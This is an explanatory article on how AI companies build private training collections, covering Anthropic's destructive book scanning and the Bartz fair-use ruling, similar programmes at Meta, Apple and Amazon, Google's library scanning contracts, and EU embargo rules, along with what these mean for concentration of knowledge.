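# Walled-off training data and the concentration of knowledge in AI companies

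## What does it mean for training data to be walled off, and what is the fear?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text. A developer assembles a corpus, a collection of text or other training material, and adjusts the model until it predicts such text well. Much of a typical corpus comes from the open web, where any developer can copy it. Other parts are walled off, meaning that only one company or a handful can get them. These include books that a company bought and scanned for itself, library scans under restrictive agreements, licensed archives, and the searches and chats of a company's own users. Some researchers, librarians and competition lawyers worry that walled-off data will let a few companies accumulate knowledge that nobody else can reach. Judging this worry requires knowing what a model takes from its corpus, how anyone can restrict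 access to something as easy to copy as text, and which "knowledge" is at stake.

### How a corpus becomes a model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a 2025 report on the law of AI training, illustrates the task with the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. A reader who reaches "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" can supply "foolishness", even without knowing the book, because the rhythm of the sentence suggests an opposite. In practice, models work on tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, and developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens.

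Inside the function sit billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. A toy version needs only two. Suppose a firm wants to predict its sales from its advertising and begins with a blind guess: sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. It checks the guess against past records, sees how far off it was, and moves the two numbers, perhaps to 50 and 7,500. A language model also begins with random weights and useless predictions. Training then takes it through one passage after another. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … x_T, the quantity to be reduced is

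loss = −[log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)]

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. A token that the model thought certain adds nothing to the loss. One to which it gave a 1 percent chance adds about 4.6. After each batch of passages the training program shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

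*Pride and Prejudice* has a speech that begins "There are few people in England", so training a model on it makes the model more likely to predict "people" after "There are few". Training on a children's novel that contains "There are few sights sadder" adjusts the same weights towards predicting "sights". Over a whole corpus, these adjustments mostly combine into general patterns of language and fact, though the model retains some passages much more exactly.

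Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of material to teach the model to follow instructions or improve at particular tasks. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rival's model may be weaker because the rival lacked chips rather than data.

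The public record shows how one company, Claude's developer Anthropic, used books to train its models. Three authors sued Anthropic, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes the process. Engineers copied selected books from a central digital library into a training set. They removed headers, footers and page numbers, converted the text into tokens, and trained on the result. They also compared mixtures with more books, fewer books and different books to see which produced the best model.

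Training produces a set of weights, and a developer can make separate decisions about releasing the weights and the corpus. Meta let outsiders download the weights of its Llama 3 models, which makes them open-weight models, but downloading a model's weights does not give anyone the texts it was trained on. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on their own servers and sell access to the models.

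### Why anyone can fence in text

Economists call a good non-rival if one person can use it without leaving less for others. In *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, Jones and Tonetti (2019) contrast data with a kilogram of rice. Rice is used up when someone eats it, but any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at once. Jones and Tonetti add that if factory equipment were non-rival too, every car worker could use the whole industry's equipment at the same time.

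A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it, and this is a separate property. Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, described technology in 1990 as non-rival and partially excludable, and text for training fits the same description. A bookseller's stock, a newspaper's archive and a search engine's logs could serve every developer in the world without wearing out. Their holders can still lock the door. (Land is rival, which matters for any comparison with the enclosure of the commons.)

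Jones and Tonetti have a simple model of what locking the door costs. They use makers of self-driving cars as the example. Each of N firms produces output Y from labour and data, and the data available to a firm is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here x is the share of its own data that the firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the importance of its own data relative to everyone else's. When x̃ is zero, each firm learns only from its own cars. As an illustration, if there are ten firms, α is one half and each firm uses all its own data, the bracket equals 0.5 when the firms share nothing and 5.5 when they share everything. Full sharing therefore gives each firm eleven times as much data for the same output.

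Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may refuse to sell each other access to their data because a competitor could use it to drive the seller out of business. Hoarding can therefore be profitable for a firm even when it is wasteful for society. Their model suits searches, chats and driving records, which accumulate as customers use a product, better than it suits old books, which no AI company produced by serving customers. Jones and Tonetti also assume, partly for mathematical convenience, that the gains from more data have no limit.

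Some text leaks out because files are easy to copy, as pirate libraries of books show. But Jones and Tonetti point out that large datasets are in one respect easier to guard than ideas, because engineers take what they know with them when they change jobs, while a company can encrypt a big dataset and monitor who opens it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe another obstacle to trade. Buyers can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and anyone who can look at it can copy it. Cautious sellers therefore reveal little of their data, which leads cautious buyers to offer low prices.

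### Law, contract, cost and secrecy

A company can have access to data that others lack even without the signed agreement that the word "exclusive" suggests.

The law can also keep training data walled off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic could scan print books it had bought under fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. The court reasoned in part that Anthropic replaced its paper copies and did not redistribute the digital ones. Anthropic therefore could not rely on that reasoning to give the scans to a university or a competitor, even if it wanted to.

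A contract can also wall off material that is publicly visible. Anyone can watch a YouTube video, but Google, which owns YouTube and trains its own models on the videos, has told other companies that training on them breaches the site's terms of service (Radsch, 2026, *Layered Data, Layered Power*).

Expense can also wall off data. Anthropic spent "many millions of dollars" on print books, many of them second-hand, and then paid to have them scanned. Competitors are allowed to do the same. A company of Google's size can easily afford it, but the expense would keep out a university department about as effectively as a legal ban would.

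A company can also wall off its training data by keeping its choices secret. A rival may own the same texts and still not know which ones are worth training on, or in what proportions. During the lawsuit, Anthropic handed over a spreadsheet showing the composition of its data mixes and later took it back, and the dispute over it was still open when the judge ruled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes disclosure about training data across the industry as limited and inconsistent, but grants that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information.

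Anthropic's scanned books are behind three of these walls because they were expensive to make, copyright restricts passing them on, and outsiders do not know how the company used them. Removing one wall can leave the others in place. For example, requiring the company to publish the list of titles would end much of the secrecy but would not give competitors any of the text.

### Where the data come from

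How data is walled off depends a good deal on its source. Courtney Radsch, director of the Center for Journalism at the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly think tank, sorts the inputs of AI systems into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| First-party data | Search queries, posts, usage logs | The data arise inside a company's own products |
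| Licensed data | Publishers' archives, Reddit's discussions | Price and contract terms |
| Public data | Government datasets, news sites, open web pages | Often nothing, though copyright, site terms or blocked crawlers may |
| Synthetic data | Text that a model writes for training | The need for a good model to write it |

The data in the first row are the most closed. A newcomer without a search engine has no search queries and cannot get them by scraping. Licensed data are less closed than they look, since Radsch reviewed the publicly known deals and found explicit exclusivity "extraordinarily rare". She is more concerned that an advantage in one category strengthens the others. Public data are becoming less accessible to AI companies. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of the world's web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default.

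The scheme has no clear place for books that a company buys and scans. They are not first-party data in the usual sense, nobody licensed them for training, and they are not on the open web. Radsch counts the great mass of archives not yet digitised as a reason to doubt that access to other people's data will decide the contest. These archives could also support the opposite conclusion. If digitising them costs millions and the law discourages sharing the result, they are an opportunity mainly for those who can pay.

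The U.S. Copyright Office observes that licensed and non-public material may appeal to developers both for its quality and because competitors may not be able to get it.

### What "knowledge" might mean

The claim that AI companies are locking up knowledge could refer to the source texts, what a model has learned from them, or what a company finds out by using the model. A company can lock up some of these without locking up the others.

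Anthropic scanned a copy of *The Feather Thief*, one of the works in the Anthropic case, by Kirk Wallace Johnson. Readers can buy the book just as before, but they don't have a machine-readable copy in a collection of millions, which a developer or a historian searching for patterns across a century of print would want. The problem would be more serious for a book with few surviving copies.

It is harder to say exactly what a model learns. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, data is an ingredient, while a trained program is closer to an idea, a set of instructions for making something. AI companies told the U.S. Copyright Office that a model contains no copy of its training texts, only statistical relationships between tokens. Publishers answered with examples of models reproducing texts word for word. Both sides have a point, because a statistical pattern can be as general as a habit of grammar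 or as specific as an exact paragraph. One study found that a language model had memorised at least 1 percent of its corpus of more than 200 million documents. What the weights contain can also differ from what users receive. In the Anthropic case, where filtering software sat between the models and their users, the judge assumed that the models had memorised the authors' books almost verbatim, but noted that the authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies.

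Companies may also keep discoveries made with a model secret, and that secrecy may have little to do with the training corpus. Companies run some systems only internally, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists these among the systems that outsiders understand least. In 2025, for instance, an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level. Outsiders could read about the result but could not try the model on their own problems. A company in that position could publish what it finds, patent it or keep it secret, even if every text in its corpus were free online.

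### The fear, step by step

In April 2026 Authors Alliance's *The Public Interest Corpus* put the worry in a moderate form. The organisation, an American non-profit that represents authors who want their work to be widely read, had spent more than a year asking how research libraries could supply books for AI training and research. It wanted to avoid reinforcing a concentration of access to texts that it already saw among a few well-resourced companies. The stronger fear, that such companies will end up with knowledge that everyone else has lost the means to reach, needs a longer argument:

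1. A few companies hold corpora that others cannot get.
2. Those corpora make their models know more.
3. Rivals cannot match the models by other means.
4. The lead grows over time.
5. The public cannot reach the knowledge in another way.

Each step can fail separately. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that most data licences are non-exclusive, so the same archive may be available to other buyers. They also warn that most deals stay private. Even an exclusive corpus can add little to a model already trained on most of the web, and the U.S. Copyright Office treats the effect of additional data on a model's abilities as an open question. If the data does help a great deal, competitors may still catch up, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

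A lead also doesn't have to grow. A company might keep a fixed advantage for years, or lose it when others digitise the same books. And a model far ahead of its rivals might answer anyone's questions for a small fee, while the texts it was trained on remain available in libraries.

The argument has five steps, and all of them must hold. Someone who gave each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument only about a one in three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But some concerns remain even if a step fails. If the lead is real but stays constant instead of growing, it still harms competitors and their customers. If the public can get the knowledge another way, the remaining dispute is about competition between companies, which is a smaller matter than a loss of knowledge and calls for different remedies.

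## How are printed books being turned into private training collections?

Printed books give the best evidence for the first step of that argument, that a few companies hold corpora others cannot get. Lawsuits by authors brought out papers that the companies had meant to keep private. Anthropic's programme, Project Panama, began in early 2024. It used destructive scanning, which means cutting the spine off a book so that the loose pages can run through a fast scanner. In a planning document, staff described an "effort to destructively scan all the books in the world" and added, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." The Washington Post found the document among court filings, and *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan* (Price, 2026) reprints part of the newspaper's account.

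The secrecy lasted about two years. Both sides in the authors' lawsuit, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had asked the court to seal a great deal of material. In January 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California complained of an "epidemic of oversealing" in its *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) and let the parties keep only their most recent, narrower redactions. More than 4,000 pages then became public.

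### Project Panama, step by step

In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His task was to get "all the books in the world" with as little "legal/practice/business slog" as possible, according to a later court ruling quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. At a meeting in March, staff talked about buying books from the Strand, a large second-hand bookshop in New York. They also discussed approaching the New York Public Library, or "a new library that is chronically underfunded". It isn't clear that any of this went further, and the Strand says it sold Anthropic nothing.

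The books came from the ordinary book trade instead, often in batches of tens of thousands. Suppliers included the used-book dealers Better World Books and World of Books. Friedman also names the wholesalers Ingram and Baker & Taylor in *Anthropic possibly purchased 1 million print books*.

A scanning firm then turned each book into a PDF file with machine-readable text. Its proposal described a hydraulic machine that would "neatly cut" the books, production scanners for the pages, and a recycling company that would collect what was left. According to the proposal, Anthropic needed 500,000 to two million books processed in six months, or about 2,700 to 11,000 a day.

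Nobody outside the company knows how many books it scanned or what that cost, because both figures are redacted in the published papers. The Post wrote of "millions" of books and "tens of millions of dollars", while Friedman puts the number at possibly one million or more in English. The Post's figures suggest roughly ten or twenty dollars a book, but they are too vague to support more than a guess.

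### What Anthropic thought it was buying

A second internal paper, "Data Acquisition Opportunity 2025", dated October 2024, explains why the company did this. It became public on 21 January 2026 as Exhibit 4 to Document 554 in the Bartz case, still stamped "Attorneys' Eyes Only". Open Future's *European Books Data Commons* (2026), a feasibility study for a shared collection of European library books, summarises it.

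Anthropic's staff ranked books as the most valuable written training data, more useful per token than web pages, social media or research databases, and reported that books measurably improved the company's models. Open Future trusts this ranking more than it would a public statement because Anthropic was using it to decide how to spend money. That is reasonable, but people planning a purchase tend to think well of it, and Open Future itself wants to show that demand for books exists.

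Anthropic's staff estimated that there are about 130 million unique books in the world and that only a fraction are for sale. Even two million scanned titles would be about 1.5 percent of that total. After a few months of buying, each order contained fewer titles that the company did not already have. The staff noted that libraries hold most of the books that booksellers cannot supply.

About 90 percent of the books bought in this way were English-language fiction, because it is the cheapest and easiest to buy in bulk. Second-hand novels may teach a model to write, and in 2023 an Anthropic co-founder hoped books would reduce a model's "low quality internet speak". But the novels contain little that a rival could not find in the same dealers' stock, which weakens the concern that companies are locking up knowledge. The concern applies more to specialised and non-English books, which cost more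 to find. Open Future expects demand to move towards them as the cheap fiction runs out.

### Meta, Apple and Amazon

Meta, like Anthropic, has a programme to buy and scan printed books. It confirmed the programme, Project Vellum, in sworn answers to the opposing side's questions in a lawsuit. *Meta's verified answers name the executives* (2026), from the case-tracking site PayAuthors, lists the people who made or approved the decisions, including Chris Cox, Alexandr Wang and Susan Li, who approved the funding. Meta's answers leave out how many books it bought, what happened to the paper and how it used the scans. According to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), 231 authors allege in four parallel complaints that the scans trained a model called Muse Spark, but no court has ruled on that allegation.

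The evidence on Apple comes from authors suing the company in *Hendrix v. Apple*. They say it started a scanning programme called Project Borders in 2025, and the court has let Apple keep some of the details sealed, according to The Publisher's *Apple ran its own book scanning project, court papers say* (2026). The Bookseller's *Apple accused of scanning physical books for AI training* (2026) reports their claim that Apple expanded the work after finding it cheaper to buy and digitise books than to license e-books from publishers. They also quote an Apple engineer on the aim of building a repository of all the printed information in the world, according to Entangled Text's *Apple scanned print books for its AI* (2026). If the claim about price is right, a company with plenty of money chose scanning over licensing simply because it was cheaper.

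Reporters at the technology site 404 Media uncovered Amazon's operation by hiding a tracking device in a rare book that they suspected an AI company would buy. They followed the book around the country to an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas known as VGT3. Workers there told 404 Media, for *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books*, that all they do is receive huge shipments of printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages, which destroys the books.

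At least four companies appear to have separately built, or started to build, much the same kind of collection. Each has exclusive possession of its own scans but not exclusive rights to the books.

### The ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries before it began buying and scanning printed ones, and the authors' lawsuit covered both the downloads and the scans. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled on whether the copying was fair use. American judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. Alsup applied them separately to training, to the scans of purchased books, and to the pirated files. The US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, sets out whether each factor weighed for or against fair use.

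| Factor | Copies made for training | Scans of bought books | Pirated books kept in a library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For | For | Against |
| Nature of the works | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For | For | Against |
| Effect on the market | For | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative", meaning that it turned the books to a new purpose. He compared it to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books to write something different. The authors argued that training harmed their market because models would produce a flood of competing works, and because free training deprived them of licence fees. Alsup did not accept either as a harm that copyright law recognises.

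Alsup found that the scans were fair use because Anthropic had paid for the books and kept the scans to itself, and because the digital versions saved space and allowed searching. Every fair use factor weighed against the pirated library. Anthropic had no right to keep those copies indefinitely in case some proved useful, and he thought that allowing people to steal books they could buy would "destroy" the market. Buying a copy later or using the file for training did not excuse the original download.

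The ruling comes from one trial judge and does not bind other courts, and the parties settled before it could be tested on appeal. Even so, companies seem to have read it closely. Authors suing Meta say an internal slide deck labelled pirated datasets "Unsafe" and cited the Bartz ruling as the reason for Project Vellum, according to Entangled Text's *Meta called pirated book sites 'unsafe' and switched to scanning print books* (2026).

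The settlement covered only the pirated books. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 works, and to destroy the files it had allegedly taken, according to Nolan's *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (2025). In Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), the authors' lawyers said they believed it was the largest publicly reported recovery ever in US copyright litigation. A judge approved the deal in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Judge Approves $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Anthropic could have lost far more at trial. The class action covered as many as seven million books, and a defeat on that scale might have bankrupted the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*.

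The settlement came to $3,000 a book, while a used copy may have cost Anthropic ten or twenty dollars, so other companies have an obvious reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Pirate libraries are illegal, but a student and a large company can download the same files from them. Though few people intended it, the ruling and the settlement push companies away from these shared libraries and towards collections that each company pays for, keeps and may not be able to share safely.

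### Does the law reward destroying the book?

Alsup's ruling may give companies a legal reason to destroy the books they scan. Jenny List (2026) argues in *AI Book Scanning*, a column for the engineering site Hackaday, that a company that buys a book, digitises it and destroys the paper can say that only one copy exists. The ruling gives her some support, because Alsup treated the scan as a replacement for the print copy. A company that kept both would have a harder time claiming that it had merely changed the format to save shelf space.

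But Anthropic was planning Project Panama more than a year before Alsup ruled, which doesn't fit the idea that the ruling caused the destruction. There was already a practical reason to take books apart, since loose sheets go through a scanner much faster than a bound book. List remembers this from her time in publishing, and Amazon's workers gave 404 Media the same explanation.

American law does not require companies to destroy the books they scan. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) reports that Google scanned more than 40 million titles, many of them borrowed from libraries that kept the paper copies, and that the courts found this to be fair use too. Google was building a search tool, so the case does not settle what a company may do with training copies, but it does show that a scan can be lawful when the original survives. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital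 library, pioneered ways to scan books without damaging them, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic destroyed millions of print books to build its AI models* (2025).

The ruling favors companies that buy books over those that steal them. Companies destroy the books they buy because cutting them up to scan is fast and cheap, and the law gives a company that has already done so one more reason to feel comfortable about it. A judge in a later case could remove that reason by stating that a buyer may scan a book for training and keep the paper copy, but most companies would probably still cut up their books.

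### The dispute over rare books

In the summer of 2026, reports spread that AI companies were buying rare books and pulping what might be the last surviving copies. If true, this would be far worse than keeping a private collection of common books, because a company could end up with the only remaining text of a work.

The alarm started largely with ISBNdb, a company that sells data about books. In July, 404 Media reported that ISBNdb was offering to source printed books for AI companies, in orders of 1,000 to a million, and that it told prospective clients "the optics problem is real" (*AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books*). Nine days later, ISBNdb took the pages down and said that it "has never purchased, scanned, or sold a book" and that the offer had been "a test of market interest", according to a 404 Media follow-up. The retraction is convenient for ISBNdb, but nobody has produced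 a book that it sold to an AI developer. The episode is therefore better evidence that someone thought AI companies would pay for printed books than that any of them bought some.

Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, received an e-mail from a firm called 2077AI that asked for quotes on 3,001 titles, with shipping to China. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021 by publishers such as Elsevier, Wiley and Routledge, on subjects from business to medicine. He and several colleagues took the e-mail for spam. He later gave the list to Sataua (2026), who describes it in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was 'spam'*. The firm did not answer when Sataua asked what the books were for.

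German and Swiss dealers also reported unusual bulk orders for highly specialised books. Some of them named Zoom Books, a Canadian company that has been buying hundreds of thousands of nonfiction titles in Europe. Zoom Books denies the allegations and says the purchases are part of its normal trading and recycling business. The orders look like the move from cheap fiction to specialised books that one would expect from Anthropic's paper, but no one has traced them to an AI company.

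Anthropic told Sataua that it buys through regular commercial markets and that none of its programmes acquires or destroys rare or antiquarian books. The court papers are consistent with this, since they show bulk purchases from large retailers and give no sign of rare books among them. The denial covers only Anthropic. It is also narrower than it sounds, because "antiquarian" describes books that collectors want, and a 1983 engineering monograph that no collector wants can still be very scarce.

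The best argument against the alarm is that buyers order by ISBN, the number behind the barcode on most modern books. List points out that the system dates only from 1970. Buyers therefore cannot use it to order a medieval manuscript, or a Victorian pamphlet that nobody has reprinted. List adds that the book trade pulps vast numbers of unsold and unwanted books every year without protest.

She goes too far when she concludes that any rare and valuable book published since 1970 is safe, because the price a collector will pay doesn't measure what a historian may one day need from a book. A local history with a print run of two hundred might sell for three euros and still be the only account of its subject. Such books have some protection, because publishers in many countries must deposit copies with a national library. The German National Library plans an extension in Leipzig with 148 kilometres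 of new shelves, enough for about thirty years of deposits, according to The Publisher.

A tracker placed in a book that 404 Media called rare showed that the book went to a building where workers cut up the books they receive. This is evidence against the claim that only bestsellers are cut up, but it doesn't show how many other copies of the book exist. To show that a company had pulped the last copy of a work, someone would have to name the title and search the world's library catalogues for it. Without that, the claim is unproven. It is also unlikely for books from before 1970, at least where buyers work from ISBN lists, because books that old generally have no ISBN.

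### What a latecomer would have to pay

Scanned books are walled off mainly by cost, since rivals may buy, cut up and scan the same titles. A million books at $15 each would cost $15 million. Open Future estimates that turning the page images into text costs about €0.002 a page with current open-source models, or some €600,000 for a million books of 300 pages each. These sums are small compared with the cost of building a leading model.

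European developers face more legal uncertainty. EU law has no general fair use rule, but it allows copying for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Old books carry no opt-out notice, but publishers can opt out by other means. A Verfassungsblog contributor also finds it unclear whether a second-hand copy counts as "lawfully accessible" under the directive.

The price of adding a new title also depends on what a company already owns. If used books cost $15 each, a new title costs $15 when a batch contains no duplicates, $30 when half the batch is duplicates, and $150 when nine-tenths is. Anthropic's cost per new title was already rising in this way in 2024. A newcomer buys few duplicates at first, so it can acquire the common titles in an older collection for less per title than the leader is paying to extend its own.

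For obscure books, that advantage becomes a disadvantage. Many companies can use the same text, but each destructive scan leaves one fewer second-hand copy to buy. If four companies each scan a popular thriller, they remove four copies from a supply of many thousands. But if dealers have only two copies of a Dutch book on drainage and two companies scan them, a third company would have to ask a library because there would be none left to buy.

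## Who controls the scans of public library books?

Libraries hold most of the books that a company cannot buy second-hand, and Google began scanning them two decades before AI developers started cutting up paperbacks to scan them. In 2004 Google announced a plan to digitise the collections of major research libraries, including those of Harvard, Michigan and Oxford. It paid for the scanning and gave each library a digital copy of its books, under a contract that limited what the library could do with that copy. Those contracts still determine who can train a model on millions of old books.

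### What the libraries signed

Most of Google's contracts with libraries are secret, but the ones that the Dutch Royal Library and the British Library signed in 2010 and 2011 are public. A law clinic at the University of Amsterdam analysed both at Open Future's request and interviewed some of the people involved. *Demonopolizing the European Public Domain* (Arends, de Bont and Rosenberg, 2024) sets out the terms. The Dutch library promised at least 160,000 public-domain volumes and the British Library at least 250,000. Google paid for its own staff, the scanning equipment and insurance, while the libraries paid to find, move and catalogue the books and to store the files.

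Each book produced two digital copies, and the rights in them differ.

| Use of a public-domain book | Google's copy | The library's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the whole text online | Allowed, and free for readers | Allowed for non-commercial research and study |
| Selling or licensing the text | Allowed | Only with Google's written permission |
| Passing on the files in bulk | Allowed | Only to non-commercial bodies that Google approves and that do not compete with it |

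The library must also block bulk downloading from its website. These limits last for an embargo period of 15 years from the day Google delivers the file. Anyone can save one of the books as a PDF from Google Books, but a company that wants the whole collection for a commercial model has to ask Google.

In return, Google had to give readers free access to the full text. If it stopped providing access and did not restore it within 30 days of a complaint from the library, the limits on the library's copy would end. Arends and colleagues know of no case in which this happened.

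The librarians interviewed disliked the word "exclusive". The Dutch contract lets the library have someone else scan the same books again, and academic researchers and people working on non-commercial, open-source AI regularly ask for the files. A former Google employee said the company's position is that a commercial rival can wait 15 years or pay for its own scanning. But not many rivals could afford that, and the libraries had never heard from another company proposing a project of this kind. A university laboratory may well get the files, which makes these scans more accessible than Anthropic's, but a start-up that hopes to sell a model would need commercial rights, which the contract reserves for Google.

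### HathiTrust

In 2008 a group of American research libraries founded HathiTrust, a shared digital library, and most of Google's library partners put their copies of the scans into it. HathiTrust can show anyone the full text of a public-domain book. For a book in copyright, it generally offers only a search that lists the pages where a word appears but doesn't show them.

Libraries whose books Google scanned have limited freedom to hand over the scans in bulk, even for old books. Open Future traces this to a settlement of the lawsuits over Google Books. However, a judge rejected the main settlement, so the libraries' contracts with Google are a more likely cause. The limits vary, since Harvard has published a large dataset for AI developers from Google's scans of its books.

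### The settlement that Judge Chin rejected

In the United States, Google scanned books that were still in copyright as well as old ones, without asking the copyright owners. Google has given a public breakdown only once, for the first seven million library books. According to an essay by a librarian in the magazine Asterisk, about one million were in the public domain, one million were in copyright and in print, and five million were in copyright but out of print. Many of those five million are "orphan works", whose owners nobody can find.

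Authors and publishers sued Google in 2005. In 2008 the two sides proposed a settlement that would cost Google $125 million, and they amended it in 2009. Judge Denny Chin describes the terms in his 2011 opinion in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*. Google would pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, if the copyright owner claimed the money. It could sell subscriptions to the collection and access to single books, and place advertisements beside their pages. Google would keep a tenth of the revenue for its costs and give the owners 70 percent of the rest, or 63 percent of the total.

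Google would need the copyright owner's permission to show any text from a book in print, but it could show text from an out-of-print book until the owner told it to stop. An independent trustee, the Unclaimed Works Fiduciary, would make some decisions for missing owners, including on prices. Money that nobody claimed within five years could help pay for the search for owners, and after ten years it could go to literary charities.

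The settlement would have given Google a monopoly over orphan works, the books whose copyright owners cannot be found, even though its rights were formally non-exclusive and any owner could license the same book to Amazon or Microsoft. Google would have been able to sell an orphan work because its owner had not objected, while a competitor would have needed permission from an owner who could not be found.

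The court received about 500 submissions, most of them opposing the settlement, and about 6,800 authors and other rights holders opted out. The objectors included Amazon and Microsoft, which had businesses to protect, but also the US Department of Justice and many authors. Chin rejected the settlement on 22 March 2011. He accepted that a universal digital library would benefit many people and found that most of the usual tests favoured approval, but concluded that the deal "would simply go too far".

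Chin rejected the settlement partly because it went beyond what the rules on class actions permit, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The authors had sued over scanning and the display of short excerpts, but the settlement would have licensed the sale of entire books for years to come. IPWatchdog's *The Google Book Settlement and Orphan Works* (2011) reports that he also thought Congress should decide what happens to unclaimed books. He wrote that Google's control over searches of orphan books would "further entrench" its power in the search market, a passage quoted with approval by Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had opposed the deal.

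Chin urged the parties to revise the settlement to cover only owners who opted in. That would have addressed many of the objections, but it would have left out the orphan works, because their owners could not be found to opt in.

Google later won the lawsuit on fair use grounds and could go on showing excerpts. Congress has still not passed a law on orphan works. The essay in Asterisk argues that readers lost out when Chin rejected the settlement, because they could otherwise buy access to millions of books that now sit unread on Google's servers. This is a serious loss, and the rejection did not take the scans away from Google or give them to anyone else.

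Approval could have made AI developers more unequal, though. The settlement also allowed Google "non-display uses" of books, even those in print, in which no reader sees the text. It was not written with chatbots in mind, but Google might well have argued later that training was such a use. Google would then have had a licence for millions of copyrighted books, while its rivals had to defend their use of books in court.

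### Fifteen years or ten

The books Google scanned in Europe are out of copyright, so the main dispute is over how long the embargo lasts. Open Future estimates that Google scanned about 4.5 million volumes from European libraries, mostly between 2008 and 2016. Most of the contracts appear to set a 15-year embargo.

The European Union's Open Data Directive of 2019 sets a shorter norm. Under Article 12(3), exclusive rights over digitised cultural works "shall in general not exceed 10 years". Rights that last longer must be reviewed in the eleventh year and every seven years after that.

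If Google delivered the file of a Dutch book in 2012, the library can release it in bulk in 2027 under the contract. The ten-year norm would have allowed this in 2022.

Each file's embargo runs from the date Google delivered it, so the effect on a whole collection depends on when Google did the scanning. As of December 2026, a 15-year embargo has ended for files delivered up to December 2011. A ten-year embargo would have ended for files delivered up to December 2016. The five years between those dates cover more than half of the main scanning period.

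A firm cap would therefore have a large effect. Open Future estimates that it would free at least 2 million volumes, on top of the 0.5 to 1.5 million that are already free. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain, also gives a figure of 2 million. Both organisations want wider access, and outsiders cannot check most of the contracts, but the figure is plausible given the dates.

The ten-year norm is already law, but COMMUNIA's *How could the Digital Omnibus save Public Domain books from exclusive arrangements?* reports no known agreement between a European library and a major commercial partner that complies with it. There is also no evidence that anyone has carried out the reviews. Some early partners are still under contracts that give Google's side permanent exclusive access.

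The words "in general" let a library and its partner agree on a longer period so long as a review follows. The directive does not specify who should carry out this review, who may demand one, or what would count as failing it. Its preamble mentions only changes in technology, finance and administration since the agreement was signed. Arends and colleagues point out that an exclusive right could in theory survive repeated reviews indefinitely.

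A library would also have to start the dispute with the partner that paid for its scans, relying on a rule that might not bind that partner, and few libraries have wanted to. The directive requires the parties to publish such arrangements, but confidentiality clauses prevent many libraries from even discussing theirs.

In April 2026 COMMUNIA asked lawmakers to turn the ten-year norm into a fixed maximum and to delete the review clause. It wanted them to do this through the Digital Omnibus, a package in which the European Commission was moving the directive's rules into another law, the Data Act. COMMUNIA also suggested making libraries publish their agreements on their websites.

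COMMUNIA describes this as a clarification that would place no new obligations on private partners, but that is hard to accept because COMMUNIA also wants existing agreements to comply. A company with a contractual right to 15 years would lose five of them. A better defence of the amendment is that lawmakers always intended the ten-year limit and companies have had since 2019 to prepare for it.

Google may make part of the argument unnecessary. In July 2026, Open Future expected it to offer all its partner libraries new terms, with an embargo of ten years from delivery that would also apply to past scans. The forecast is based on talks between Google and the libraries. If Google makes the offer, most of the 2 million volumes could be released without a change in the law, but this would depend on Google's consent, and a later partner could still insist on a 15-year embargo.

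Google would give up fairly little. By the time a file leaves a ten-year embargo, the company has had a decade to use it.

### Would anyone else have paid?

The librarians who spoke to Arends and colleagues were grateful to Google. One library could supply 300,000 books, far more than it could have afforded to scan itself, and the project made its collection available to readers around the world. The project also pushed libraries to improve their own online services. If the choice in 2010 was between a scan with a 15-year embargo and no scan at all, the embargo left no one worse off, since an unscanned book is not available for training either.

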